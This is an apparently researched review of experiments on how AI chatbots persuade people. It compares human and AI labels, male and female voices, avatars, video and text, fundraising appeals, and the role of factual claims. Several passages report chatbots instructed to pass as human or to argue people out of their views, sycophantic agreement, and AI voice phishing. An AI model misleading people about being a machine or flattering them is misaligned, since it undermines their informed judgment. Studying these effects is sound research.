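People and chatbots write differently, so an experiment that compares a real person with a real chatbot can't isolate the effect of believing that one is talking to a machine. Some researchers therefore have one language model write every reply and tell half of the participants that they are talking to a person. Any difference between the two groups' opinions must then come from what they were told.

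The label can still affect people by changing the conversation. Someone who thinks a person is listening may write longer or ruder messages, and the model will respond to those messages. The design keeps the author the same but lets the words vary, so it measures the label's total effect. Measuring the direct effect would require everyone to read the same text.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of studies by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening, with what they believed was either a chatbot or another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and tried to persuade participants of the opposite of their original view. Participants argued less and were persuaded more when they believed they were talking to a chatbot.

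Tomaino and Jung think people argue less with AI because they don't expect to persuade it. This gives them less reason to come up with objections, so they spend less effort defending their own views. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance.

This clever explanation makes a distinctive prediction, which is that people who learn that a particular chatbot can be persuaded should argue with it more and yield to it less. But people could also have argued less because they had already been persuaded and had less to object to. The labels may also have suggested different levels of knowledge. "Another participant" is an ordinary person, while a chatbot was presumably trained on a lot of writing about exercise. To isolate the effect of being a machine, the study should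 have described the human as a fitness expert or the chatbot as poorly informed.

A larger experiment on a political subject found no effect of the label. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that American states charge their residents. It introduced itself to some people as an AI and to others as a human. The experiment had 5,198 participants in total, some of whom watched a video instead of talking to the chatbot.

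Talking to the chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, compared with a control group that watched an unrelated video. The difference between presenting the chatbot as a human and as an AI was 0.00 points immediately (standard error 0.033) and 0.018 points five weeks later (standard error 0.038). Judging by the immediate result, presenting it as a human probably didn't raise or lower its effect by more than about 0.065 points, or just under a fifth.

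This result means little if hardly anyone believed the chatbot's claim to be human. People can be good at recognising a language model in some settings. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that 94% of those who had dealt with an AI adviser recognised it as one in an exit survey. Chen's participants had less evidence to judge by, since they exchanged only a few messages with their chatbot, but they were taking an online survey and may have expected a bot. Disbelief is less of a problem for Tomaino's studies, because it would have shrunk the difference between the labels, and they still found one.

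People who get advice from real humans are much worse at telling whether their adviser is a human or an AI. In the same 2026 study, 53% of them thought their adviser was an AI. They were persuaded about as often as those who thought it was a person. The study did not assign these beliefs at random, so other differences between the two groups could have hidden an effect. Still, the result fits Chen's better than Tomaino's.

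The subjects of the conversations may explain part of the disagreement. Most people have no stake in when others exercise and can easily give up their view if they don't feel like arguing. Many Americans already have firm opinions on immigration and know the usual arguments, so they may defend their position against anyone. The chatbots' instructions may be another reason. Chen's chatbot was instructed to build rapport by showing vulnerability. When presented as human, it could do that with a story about its own family, but it couldn't when presented as an AI. If those stories helped, they could have cancelled out an advantage of the AI label.

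### The same text under three labels

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on single messages instead of conversations. In the experiment, 1,601 Americans each read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that the author was an expert AI model, some that it was a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The wording of each message was the same in all three groups, and both labels mentioned expertise, so the experiment did not compare a knowledgeable machine with an ordinary person.

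The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The increase was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The increases with the AI label and with no label differed by only 0.11 points. Most people noticed and believed the labels, with 94.6% of the AI group and 89.3% of the human group naming the author they had been told.

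The paper's title slightly overstates its evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the AI label against the human label runs from a loss of 2.89 points to a gain of 0.80, so the data are compatible with an AI label that removes three tenths of a message's effect. For a law that requires labels on AI-generated text, the better comparison is with no label, since the text would otherwise be unlabeled. The largest plausible loss in that comparison is 1.73 points, or less than a fifth of the effect. That comparison is also slightly imperfect, because 31% of the people who saw no label guessed that an AI had written the message.

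Gallegos and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the people who did not believe the label, and the gap between AI and human authors grew to 1.82 points (p = 0.063). But they dropped 74 people from the human group and only 29 from the AI group. If sceptical people are harder to persuade, removing more of them from the human group would widen the gap by itself, so the analysis that includes everyone is safer.

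The label did seem to matter to older people, whose scores were 3.13 points lower with the AI label than with the human label. This result was only just statistically significant after correcting for the five characteristics tested (p = 0.044), so it may not hold up, but it matches older raters' more negative reactions to the simulated companions.

If Tomaino's explanation is right, labels should matter in a conversation but not in printed text, where readers can't argue back. The experiment with three labels fits this prediction, but Chen's does not, because people could argue with that chatbot.

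### People object to AI messages that persuade them

Earlier research gave good reason to expect that people would rate a text lower if it was labelled as AI-written. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Teigen and colleagues in which people rated an argument as less persuasive when an "AI expert" had supposedly written it than when a human expert had. In other experiments, Zhang and Gosline found that people rated AI-written advertising and advocacy above human-written texts when they didn't know the source. When they knew the source, they rated the same texts more favourably if they thought a human had written them.

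These experiments measured what people thought of a text, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured how much readers' opinions changed. Chen and colleagues point out that a message's perceived persuasiveness rarely correlates with its actual effect. A reader who sees that an AI wrote something may rate it lower on principle and still remember its best argument.

People may also dislike the idea of an AI trying to persuade them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described a political campaign to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. The campaign would use either human campaigners or an AI chatbot, to either inform or persuade voters. In both countries, people found the AI campaign less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom than the human one. They also trusted the organisation behind it less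 and were more inclined to avoid future campaigns.

The AI did consistently worse on every outcome except willingness to take part. Nobody in this experiment talked to a chatbot, so the results only show how people react to the prospect of one. But they suggest that a campaign could change the minds of those who talk to its chatbot and annoy a larger number who only hear about it. An experiment on persuasion would miss that annoyance.

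### When a chatbot asks for money

*Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 76 people talked with a chatbot that represented a charity. For half of them, the chatbot had a name, a picture and a backstory. These features did not increase donations, and they gave people a worse impression of the chatbot.

However, only about 38 people talked to each version of the chatbot, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate rise or fall in donations.

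A change of wording had a clearer effect in a survey of 609 people. *Legitimization of paltry favors effect and chatbot-moderated fundraising* tested a chatbot with no picture, a picture of a robot or a picture of a human. Each version made either a standard appeal or one using an old fundraising technique, which makes even a tiny gift seem acceptable ("even a penny will help"). The second appeal made people more willing to donate, partly through guilt and concern for their self-image. The survey measured willingness to donate, not actual donations.

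Thomas Talhelm of the University of Chicago and colleagues at Renmin University found that the best way to tell a story depends on who is supposedly telling it. In their first study, described in Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?*, 345 people read an appeal for a seriously ill girl. The appeal told her story in the first or third person and came from either a human or an AI fundraiser. Each reader had 100 tokens to keep or give, which the researchers later converted into real money.

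| Average gift, in tokens | First person ("I") | Third person ("she") |
|---|---|---|
| AI fundraiser | 69.8 | 44.8 |
| Human fundraiser | 50.2 | 74.7 |

If the four groups were about the same size, people gave an average of 57 tokens to the AI and 62 to the human. This small overall difference combines two larger, opposite effects. The AI received 30 fewer tokens per donor than the human with third-person stories, but 20 more with first-person stories. Researchers who tested only one type of story would have missed this reversal.

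The pattern surprised Talhelm, who had expected a machine that says "I" to seem strange. He suggests that people suspect human fundraisers of bias when they ask for money, and participants did rate human fundraisers as more manipulative than the AI for the same appeal. A simpler explanation is that readers may take the AI's "I" as the girl's own words, passed on by a machine, because nobody thinks an AI has fallen ill. A human fundraiser who says "I" seems to be asking for themselves, while one who says "she" is vouching for someone else.

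A second study, with 355 people and a story about an orphaned student, tested two explanations for the pattern. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Fundraisers* (2025) reports that sympathy for the person in need explained it, and the business school says the fundraiser's credibility did not. In a third study, with 663 people, the pattern disappeared when the appeal was for an anonymous group instead of a particular person.

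The effect is large enough to call for caution. The reported margins of error imply that donations in the first study had a standard deviation of about 23 tokens, so switching between "I" and "she" changed them by a full standard deviation. In the most favourable meta-analysis, pictures of eyes changed amounts and ratings by about an eighth of a standard deviation. It would be surprising if a change of pronoun had eight times the effect of pictures of eyes. A replication by another team would be more informative than a fourth study by the same team.

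Everyone who read an AI appeal in these studies knew that an AI had written it. AI messages designed to pass as human did worse when the team tested them. A charity may therefore have little to gain from hiding that it uses a chatbot, and it would risk a scandal if donors found out.

People in Talhelm's studies read an appeal and could not reply. *Donations in the digital age* (Dadic and colleagues, University of Bern, 2025) describes a registered experiment in which people earn money by counting zeros and then decide how much of it to give to a well-known charity. They enter the amount in an online form, tell a chatbot, or tell a real person in a live chat. The team expects the form to bring in the least and the person the most, because people care more about how they look when someone is watching. A 2026 conference abstract from the same team (Hafner, Essl and colleagues) still gives only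 predictions, not results.

Unlike the one-author experiments, the Bern experiment doesn't deceive anybody. Participants can check whether they are talking to a chatbot or a person by asking the chatbot for a poem or starting a live call with the person. The drawback is that the person's replies will differ from the chatbot's, although both work from the same instructions. The planned sample of 519 is also only large enough to detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Talhelm's human fundraisers beat the AI by about 0.2 standard deviations, averaged over both kinds of story, and the Bern experiment could easily miss a difference that small.

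### Why people don't always follow the adviser they like

In four of these experiments, the researchers made a chatbot or voice agent more human-like and measured both what people thought of it and what they did:

| Experiment | Impression of the human-like version | Behaviour towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Scott-Sharoni, moral choices | More likeable | Followed less |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | More human-like, no more competent | No general rise in trust with money |
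| Tsuchiya and Baba | More useful in some tasks | No more conformity on average |
| *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* | Worse | No change in donations |

A better impression did not increase compliance in any of these experiments, nor did a worse one reduce it. Some of them could have missed a modest link, but in the Georgia Tech experiment liking and compliance moved in opposite directions.

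When people take advice, they mostly want to know whether it is right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people were more likely to follow an AI adviser if its earlier answers had been helpful, though a helpful record had no such effect for human advisers. A name and a warm manner aren't evidence of accuracy, and in the six-country experiment they didn't change how competent people thought the chatbot was. If people judge advice this way, a human-like cue should increase compliance only if it makes the adviser seem better at the job, as a doctor's coat might.

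Tomaino's findings suggest another reason. If people argue less with a machine because they think its mind is made up, they may argue more with one that seems human because it also seems more open to persuasion. They would then like the human-like agent better but also resist it more, as they might a friend they enjoy debating. This could explain the moral choices at Georgia Tech, but it explains the trivia results less well, because people there only had to keep or change an answer.

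Questionnaires can also create the impressions they are supposed to measure. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues first surveyed 1,100 people in ten countries, and 75% rated the chatbot as at least somewhat conscious on a scale. When people described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They wrote about the flow of the conversation, how well the chatbot understood their point of view and how fast it replied. Ratings of warmth or trust may be similarly shallow, and there is no reason to expect a shallow opinion to affect what someone does with money.

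Donations may depend on how donors feel about the person in need, rather than how they feel about the chatbot. Talhelm's readers gave more when they felt more for the sick girl or the orphaned student, and the fundraiser's credibility didn't explain the difference. A charming chatbot could even distract donors if they end up thinking about its backstory instead of the patient's.

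## Does a voice, face or video persuade more than text?

In 2025, Ethan Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young University and Purdue University tested whether an AI's voice affects how far people change their minds. An AI system phoned about 4,300 American adults and argued with them about government spending, using a man's voice for some and a woman's for others. The researchers published the experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

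### Male and female voices on the phone

Research on politics often finds women less persuasive than men, although the evidence is mixed. Dolan (2026) describes two explanations in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more*. Listeners may give speakers less authority when their gender doesn't fit the subject, for example when a woman talks about defence. Or men and women may argue differently, for instance in how tentative they are.

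Earlier studies give some support to the idea that voice matters. In two 2015 experiments, voters tended to prefer candidates with lower-pitched voices, which they associated with strength and competence. But in another study, women's political essays were more persuasive than men's when readers didn't know who had written them. Perhaps a woman's voice makes her arguments less persuasive, but these results are hard to compare because one concerns candidates and the other essays. A live experiment with human speakers wouldn't settle the question either, because even trained actors struggle to keep their speech habits constant in conversation. An AI caller, however, can follow the same instructions in a man's or a woman's voice.

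Participants first answered three questions about defence spending and three about aid to the poor. The team combined the answers into a score for each issue, then randomly assigned each person one of the issues and a male-sounding or female-sounding caller. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes calls of two to three minutes in which the caller asked for the person's view and then gave several arguments for the opposite one. GPT-4o wrote the replies, and one of 14 synthetic voices with various accents spoke them. Participants knew beforehand that they would deal with an AI, but the caller didn't introduce itself as one.

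The male and female voices were about equally persuasive, with no statistically significant difference between them. On average, people moved towards the caller's position, and they moved further on defence than on aid to the poor. Women changed their minds more than men did, but gender was not randomly assigned, so another difference between men and women may explain this.

Some of the change in people's answers may not be persuasion. People whose first answers happened to be more extreme than usual would tend to give milder ones the second time, even without a phone call. Because the caller always argued against the first answer, this would look like persuasion. But it would happen equally with both voices, so it shouldn't distort the comparison between them.

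The finding of no difference is informative because the experiment was large enough to detect a small one. If half of the participants heard each kind of voice, an experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations, or an even smaller one if the analysis accounts for participants' first answers. By the same calculation, Siegel's comparison of a robot's male and female voices could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or larger. Using 14 voices also makes it less likely that one unusually pleasant speaker decided the result, though 14 is a small sample of the ways men and women can sound.

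It is riskier to conclude that women's voices don't hold them back in politics. Participants expected a machine and may not have cared whether it sounded male or female. Nass and Moon argued that people apply gender stereotypes even to computers, in which case the calls should have revealed any prejudice against female voices. But if they are wrong about people used to talking machines, a woman canvassing could still face prejudice that a female-voiced AI caller doesn't.

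The overall result may also hide a smaller effect. *The Sound of Persuasion*, a summary from Busby's laboratory, reports "important penalties" for female voices that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes, and none for male voices. A more cautious account describes a slight loss of persuasiveness in an exploratory analysis that needs further testing.

Both findings can be true. Suppose a female voice persuades 0.1 standard deviations less than a male voice when it argues against the stereotype, and equally well otherwise. If half of the calls argue against the stereotype, the overall gap is 0.05, which even this experiment could miss. The penalty could also be due to chance. A researcher who separately tests four positions (more or less spending on defence, more or less on aid) has nearly a one-in-five chance of finding at least one "significant" difference when there are none.

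A study of AI assistants found the same lopsided pattern, which makes the penalty slightly more believable. DeAndrea (2026), in *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine*, reports that assistants people perceived as very feminine were the most credible in stereotypically feminine tasks and the least credible in masculine ones. The credibility of masculine assistants did not depend on the task. However, the study measured impressions, and people who perceive an assistant as very feminine may also think most in stereotypes.

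### Tone, and voices like one's own

Jia's *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* describes a field experiment with sales chatbots in which no single voice worked best everywhere. Gentle and stern tones did better than a flirtatious one. The voice's apparent age made no overall difference, and its gender mattered only in combination with its tone. Statements also did better than questions, but that is an effect of wording rather than voice.

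The effects varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether it was a weekday or a weekend. Jia therefore recommends choosing the voice to suit the situation. This may be good advice for a company that makes many calls, but the company would have to test the best-performing combinations on new customers, because the highest of many averages is usually partly due to luck. Two genders and three tones make six voices, and dividing the calls by the customer's gender and by weekday or weekend already gives 24 averages.

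A seller could also choose a voice that resembles the customer's. Kimberly Hyun of the University of Cincinnati and her co-authors published research on this in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, which Hyun described in an interview for Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026). In the first study, they calculated how similar each entrepreneur's voice was to each investor's on *Shark Tank*, a television programme in which entrepreneurs ask a panel of investors for money. The second study used Kickstarter, a website where the public funds projects. The team had no recordings of potential backers, so they measured how close each entrepreneur's voice was to the average human voice, on the theory that an average voice sounds familiar.

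Hyun concludes that people find voices similar to their own more persuasive. The University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous* (2026) likewise presents similar voices as more persuasive. This fits the 1995 experiment in which people preferred a computer whose "personality" resembled theirs. But television pitches and Kickstarter campaigns can't show that the voice was responsible. Two people sound alike partly because they share a gender, age group or home region, and an investor may prefer an entrepreneur for any of those similarities. They may also have worked in the same industry, so that the investor understands the product better.

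The Kickstarter measure also may not isolate similarity. A voice near the average isn't especially similar to that of a backer whose voice is very high or very low, so success with an average voice could reflect clarity or pleasantness instead. Cloning can separate these explanations, because an experimenter can have the same sentence spoken in different blends of the listener's voice and a stranger's without changing the speaker's background or the pitch. Hyun also discussed the point at which a clone starts to sound creepy, so more similarity may not always help.

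### Speaking instead of typing

All of Busby's participants heard a voice, so the experiment can't show whether a phone call persuades people more than a typed chat. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports that evidence on that question is still sparse. Its own large experiment has no text group either, but it does show that a spoken conversation with an AI can change opinions even when nobody instructs the AI to persuade.

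In one study, 616 people in Britain rated, on a scale from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some then spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, and could interrupt it as they would a person. The researchers either instructed the model to hold that feminism had gone too far or that it hadn't gone far enough, or gave it no position. A control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views, so that speaking about the subject couldn't by itself explain any difference.

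Opinions moved towards the position the model defended, and they moved further when it defended feminism. They also moved in favour of feminism when the model had no assigned position. All three conversation groups used the same voice software, so the differences between them came from the instructions and the conversations that followed.

Frantzi and colleagues also looked for *sycophancy*, which here meant agreeing with people or softening every challenge to them. It affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with how far their opinions moved. This would be another case of people liking an adviser without following it more. However, the model was sycophantic in nearly every conversation, leaving few others for comparison, so a blunter model might still have been more or less persuasive.

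A smaller set of experiments used both text and audio. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that an AI persuaded people more than control conversations did, both in text (32 people on set topics and 106 on topics they chose) and in audio (24 people). The p-value was lower for text than for audio, but this doesn't show that text was more persuasive, because p-values depend on group size as well as effect size. The audio participants also saw a transcript during the conversation, so they could read anything they failed to hear, which people on the phone couldn't do.

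People talk differently from how they type, and a proper comparison of voice and text would have to account for this. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed 957 debates between students and an AI. Spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than typed ones, but they also covered a wider range of ideas. If one channel proved more persuasive in such debates, the cause could be the sound of the voice, the repetition or the extra ideas.

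Speech is also slow. The conversations in the feminism experiment averaged 1,310 words in just over ten minutes, or about 126 words a minute for both speakers combined. A text chatbot can display that many words at once, and a reader can skim them or return to a statistic. This could matter a great deal, because Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found evidence that AI's advantage over people comes from supplying more information quickly. After coaching, human experts did as well as an AI limited to human speed and length.

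A voice could have a positive direct effect on persuasion but no total effect, because speaking leaves time for fewer arguments. In an invented example, a text chatbot gives someone ten arguments in five minutes and shifts their opinion by 10 points. A voice chatbot has time for only six arguments and also shifts it by 10 points. A company choosing between the two can treat them as equally persuasive. But if six typed arguments would have shifted the opinion by only 6 points, the voice itself added 4. Researchers need to match the arguments to measure the effect of the voice, but should let both chatbots run at their natural speed when comparing them as products.

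### Adding a face

*Future You* (2025), by Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, provides the clearest comparison of text, voice and a visible speaker. Participants talked for seven minutes with an AI version of themselves several decades older, which drew on a life story the system had built from their answers to questions. One group typed, another talked with a voice, and a third talked with a realistic, artificially aged avatar whose face moved as it spoke. A control group talked with a neutral voice chatbot instead.

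The text, voice and avatar versions of the future self all made people feel more connected to their own future than the control did, with no significant differences between the three. The avatar had the largest effect on how vividly people imagined their future self, raising the score by 1.08 points, compared with 0.88 for voice and 0.86 for text.

Albrecht and colleagues conclude that the form of the conversation matters much less than how compelling it feels, but their experiment is too small to support that. It had 92 participants, or about 23 per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations. The avatar's effect had a standard error of 0.27. If the gap between avatar and text is about as uncertain, the avatar's advantage could be anything from -0.3 to 0.75 points, so the avatar could be no more persuasive than text or nearly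 twice as persuasive.

The evidence that a compelling conversation matters more is also weak. People who rated the conversation as more persuasive felt closer to their future selves, with a correlation of 0.39, but feeling closer could easily have led them to rate it higher.

The conversations also differed in topic. Careers were the main theme in text (52.6%), while voice and avatar encouraged more reflection on life in general (31.1% and 26.0%). So even if the avatar had done better in the experiment, the deeper topics might have been the reason. The experiment measured feelings and motivation, not whether anyone followed advice.

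Pictures of an older self may affect behaviour, though. Albrecht and colleagues cite research in which bank customers who saw artificially aged avatars of themselves were 16% more likely to contribute to a retirement account. Seeing their own face aged gives customers a reason to save, so this isn't purely an effect of presentation. Having a stranger's face read out the interest rate would be a better test of what a face adds.

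Any advantage of voice may also fade with use. Albrecht and colleagues mention a study in which voice chatbots at first reduced loneliness more than text did, but lost this advantage with longer use. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) cites a four-week randomised trial in which text and two kinds of voice did not differ significantly in their effects on loneliness or on how much people socialised. Neither result is about persuasion, but both give reason to doubt persuasion experiments that end after one seven-minute chat.

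*Whale You Go Green?* (2026) is designed to test longer-term effects. It randomly assigned people to one of four embodied AI characters, a text chatbot or no conversation, and measured their environmental attitudes and how inclined they were to act on them, with a follow-up about two months later. Using four characters helps for the same reason as using 14 voices, because people may just like one particular character. But participants had further sessions with the same character or chatbot before the follow-up, so a difference at that point would reflect repeated exposure rather than the lasting effect of a single conversation.

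Live avatars have become realistic enough to pass for people. In October 2026 the company Tavus reported that 26 of 54 people who had a video call with its avatar Griffin thought it was human, according to Protos' *Tavus call bot sparks AI scam, psychosis fears*. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 61%. The test didn't measure persuasion, though its result prompted fears that such avatars would talk old people out of their savings. They might, but in the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, a text chatbot was no more persuasive when it was presented as human. That finding doesn't apply to fraudsters who pretend to be a bank employee or a grandson, because the false identity is part of what they tell the victim.

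### Political videos

Hackenburg and colleagues report that recent studies with large enough samples found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. A video usually combines a face, a voice and other pictures. If all of these together add little, it would be surprising if one of them added a lot, unless another made the message less persuasive.

These studies are probably a better guide to persuasion than to campaigns, because people in a survey have to look at whatever the researchers show them. Someone scrolling through a phone may watch a video but ignore a paragraph, so video could be far better than text at getting attention even though it is only slightly better at changing the minds of people who pay attention. The same distinction between getting attention and changing minds applies to robots that collect for charity.

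Hackenburg and colleagues also mention that adding nonjudgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. This gives designers some reason to doubt that a sympathetically nodding avatar will persuade people, although a nonjudgmental human listener differs from an animated face.

Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with video more directly, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of either channel. In their second experiment, some people talked with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet about one of three political issues, while others watched a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement with a human speaker. The two were about equally persuasive, with the advertisement ahead by 0.001 points across the three issues combined.

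The tie between the advertisement and the chatbot doesn't show whether giving the chatbot a face would make it more persuasive, because the two differed in speaker, arguments and length as well as format. Video may be more persuasive than text, with the chatbot making up for it through better arguments, or the format may have made no difference and the arguments may have been equally good. The tie is still useful to a campaign deciding what to pay for, especially as the advertisement took less than a minute of each person's time.

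### Human speakers and AI speakers

The best-known early test of a talking AI has the same limitation. In 2024 OpenAI compared the voice version of GPT-4o with human speakers. The AI's recorded clips shifted people's opinions 78% as much as human clips did, and its conversations shifted them 65% as much as human conversations did.

These figures don't establish whether the synthetic voice made the model less persuasive, because the people and the model also differed in what they said. To isolate the effect of the synthetic voice, OpenAI would have needed a human actor to read the model's words. It would also have needed a group that read those words on a screen to measure the effect of speech compared with text.

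The two percentages also can't show whether clips or conversations persuade more, because each is relative to a different human baseline. If a human clip shifted opinions by 5 points and a human conversation by 10, the AI's clip would shift them by 3.9 points and its conversation by 6.5, even though the conversation has the lower percentage.

The earlier ranking of humans above AI is now out of date. Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations in 2026 and found AI systems reliably more persuasive than expert humans, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. This reversal doesn't show that the voice held GPT-4o back, because models have since improved a great deal and the two comparisons used different subjects and human opponents.

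Phone fraud is the use of AI voices that worries people most, and the available figures again describe whole calls. Help Net Security's *The script, not the voice, is what makes AI voice phishing work* (2026) reports on an experiment in which 4,100 American adults listened to recordings of calls made by six commercial voice systems or by people. On average, 16.5% said they would or might do what the caller wanted, and the highest rate for any scenario was 36.1%.

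Only 6.5% of listeners gave a clear yes, so about four in five of those behind the 36.1% had answered "maybe". They were also judging a recording of somebody else's call. Real victims are under more pressure but have more to lose than people answering a survey, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The rates come from recordings of calls, so they don't measure how many people would have agreed to the same request in an email.

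### How large a comparison has to be

If a voice adds 0.1 standard deviations to the effect of a text, an experiment needs about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Measuring people's opinions well beforehand can roughly halve that number. Busby's experiment was large enough to detect an effect of this size and so, according to Hackenburg, were the studies of political video. The comparison of text, voice and avatar in *Future You* was too small.

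Size doesn't help when the groups differ in more than the cue:

| Comparison | What else differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Male or female voice on the phone | The AI's replies, as each conversation developed | No significant difference |
| Political video or text | Face, voice and pictures changed together | Small gain for video |
| Future self as text, voice or avatar | The topics people talked about | No significant difference |
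| Text chatbot or filmed advertisement | Speaker, arguments and length | No consistent difference |
| AI or human speech, GPT-4o in 2024 | Speaker and words | AI had 78% of the human effect in clips and 65% in conversations |

The studies of political video are the only large ones that test the effect of the channel, and the small gain they found is the best available guess for what a face and a voice add to the same message. It is less useful for predicting the effect in a live conversation, where the other side can hesitate, interrupt or look hurt. Busby's result is strong evidence about one property of a voice, but comparing voices that differ in that property doesn't show whether a voice persuades more than text.

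Avatars should be the easiest addition to test next. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* describes software that adds a moving face to an existing commercial voice AI without changing its voice or how it generates replies. An experimenter could switch the face on for a random half of several thousand callers. Both groups would hear the same voice, so the voice could not explain a difference in persuasion. The AI's words would still differ between the groups, because the same prompt can produce different replies and because people would react to the face, for example by talking for longer.

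## How large are presentation effects beside the effect of what is said?

Experiments with text chatbots show roughly how far an AI can persuade people without a face, voice or body. Any effect a text chatbot has must come from its words and the few presentation cues that text allows, such as writing style, response time and a name or label.

### Persuasion in a plain chat window

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated political statements from 0 to 100 before and after arguing with one of 19 language models, while others only read a 200-word message. A control group had no persuasive conversation. In the version published in *Science*, a message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 percentage points, and a conversation with the model moved them 2.94 points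 more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.60 points. For both models, the message had about two thirds of the effect of the conversation.

Newer models did better still. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants chatted for a median of 14 minutes about one of ten British policies with either an AI or a person, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Everyone used the same chat window, so neither the AI nor the people had the advantage of a face or a voice.

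| Persuader | Shift in opinion against the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp |
| AI | about 14 pp |

The AI's figure is an average over two experiments. In the first, the AI beat the elite debaters by 4.6 percentage points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues by vote, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

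Persuaders within each human group differed surprisingly little in their effect, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 pp. None of the 275 persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average, though a few should have stood out if a charming or forceful writing style made a big difference. Much of a person's charm doesn't come through in typing, however, so the same people might have differed much more on the phone.

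Text can also persuade more people than a film of a person talking. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four chatbots with a short video advertisement in favour of lower college fees for illegal immigrants. The chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 pp, compared with 13.5 pp for the advertisement. In the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots and advertisements had been about equally persuasive.

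One likely reason for the change is that the newer chatbots wrote far more. They wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, compared with 281 in the earlier experiment. A 60-second advertisement has room for perhaps 150 words. But the newer models were also more capable and had different instructions. As in 2025, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the advertisement's face and voice.

### Holding the AI to human speed

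The elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. To find out whether speed and length explained the AI's success, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed it to write about 51 words per reply for some participants and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. They also coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

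At full speed, the AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 percentage points. At human speed, its advantage was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval -1.7 to 1.6), and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

Participants also rated their partner on scales from 0 to 100. The restrictions lowered the AI's ratings for strong arguments and for how much people had learned by about 12 points each, and its ratings for understanding and enjoyment by 6 to 7 points. They raised its rating for human-likeness by 7.5 points. The restricted AI seemed more human but persuaded people less. It also made two thirds fewer claims, which may have caused the drop in persuasion, so the result doesn't show that seeming human did any harm. Any benefit from seeming human was too small to make up for the lost claims.

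The experiment can't isolate the effect of the delay because the researchers changed reply length and delay together. The AI may have lost 6 pp from the shorter replies and regained 2 pp because the wait made it seem thoughtful, or it may have lost 2 pp from the shorter replies and another 2 pp because the wait bored people. Either would produce roughly the observed loss of 4.2 pp. Testing long replies with a delay and short replies without one would have separated the two effects.

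Speed could also matter because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, long, instant replies may leave people less time to think of objections. If so, part of the AI's advantage comes from how it delivers its arguments. They doubt this, because opinions formed without much thought tend to fade quickly, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans'. Five to ten months later, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. This evidence is weak, because the remaining human effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

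### Do facts do the persuading?

Hackenburg's team attributes the AI's success in both studies to *claim density*, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. In the 2025 study, telling the AI to use facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 pp, compared with 8.34 pp for telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values, or to listen sympathetically and draw out their experiences, produced smaller effects than the simple instruction. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 pp more persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions of the AI.

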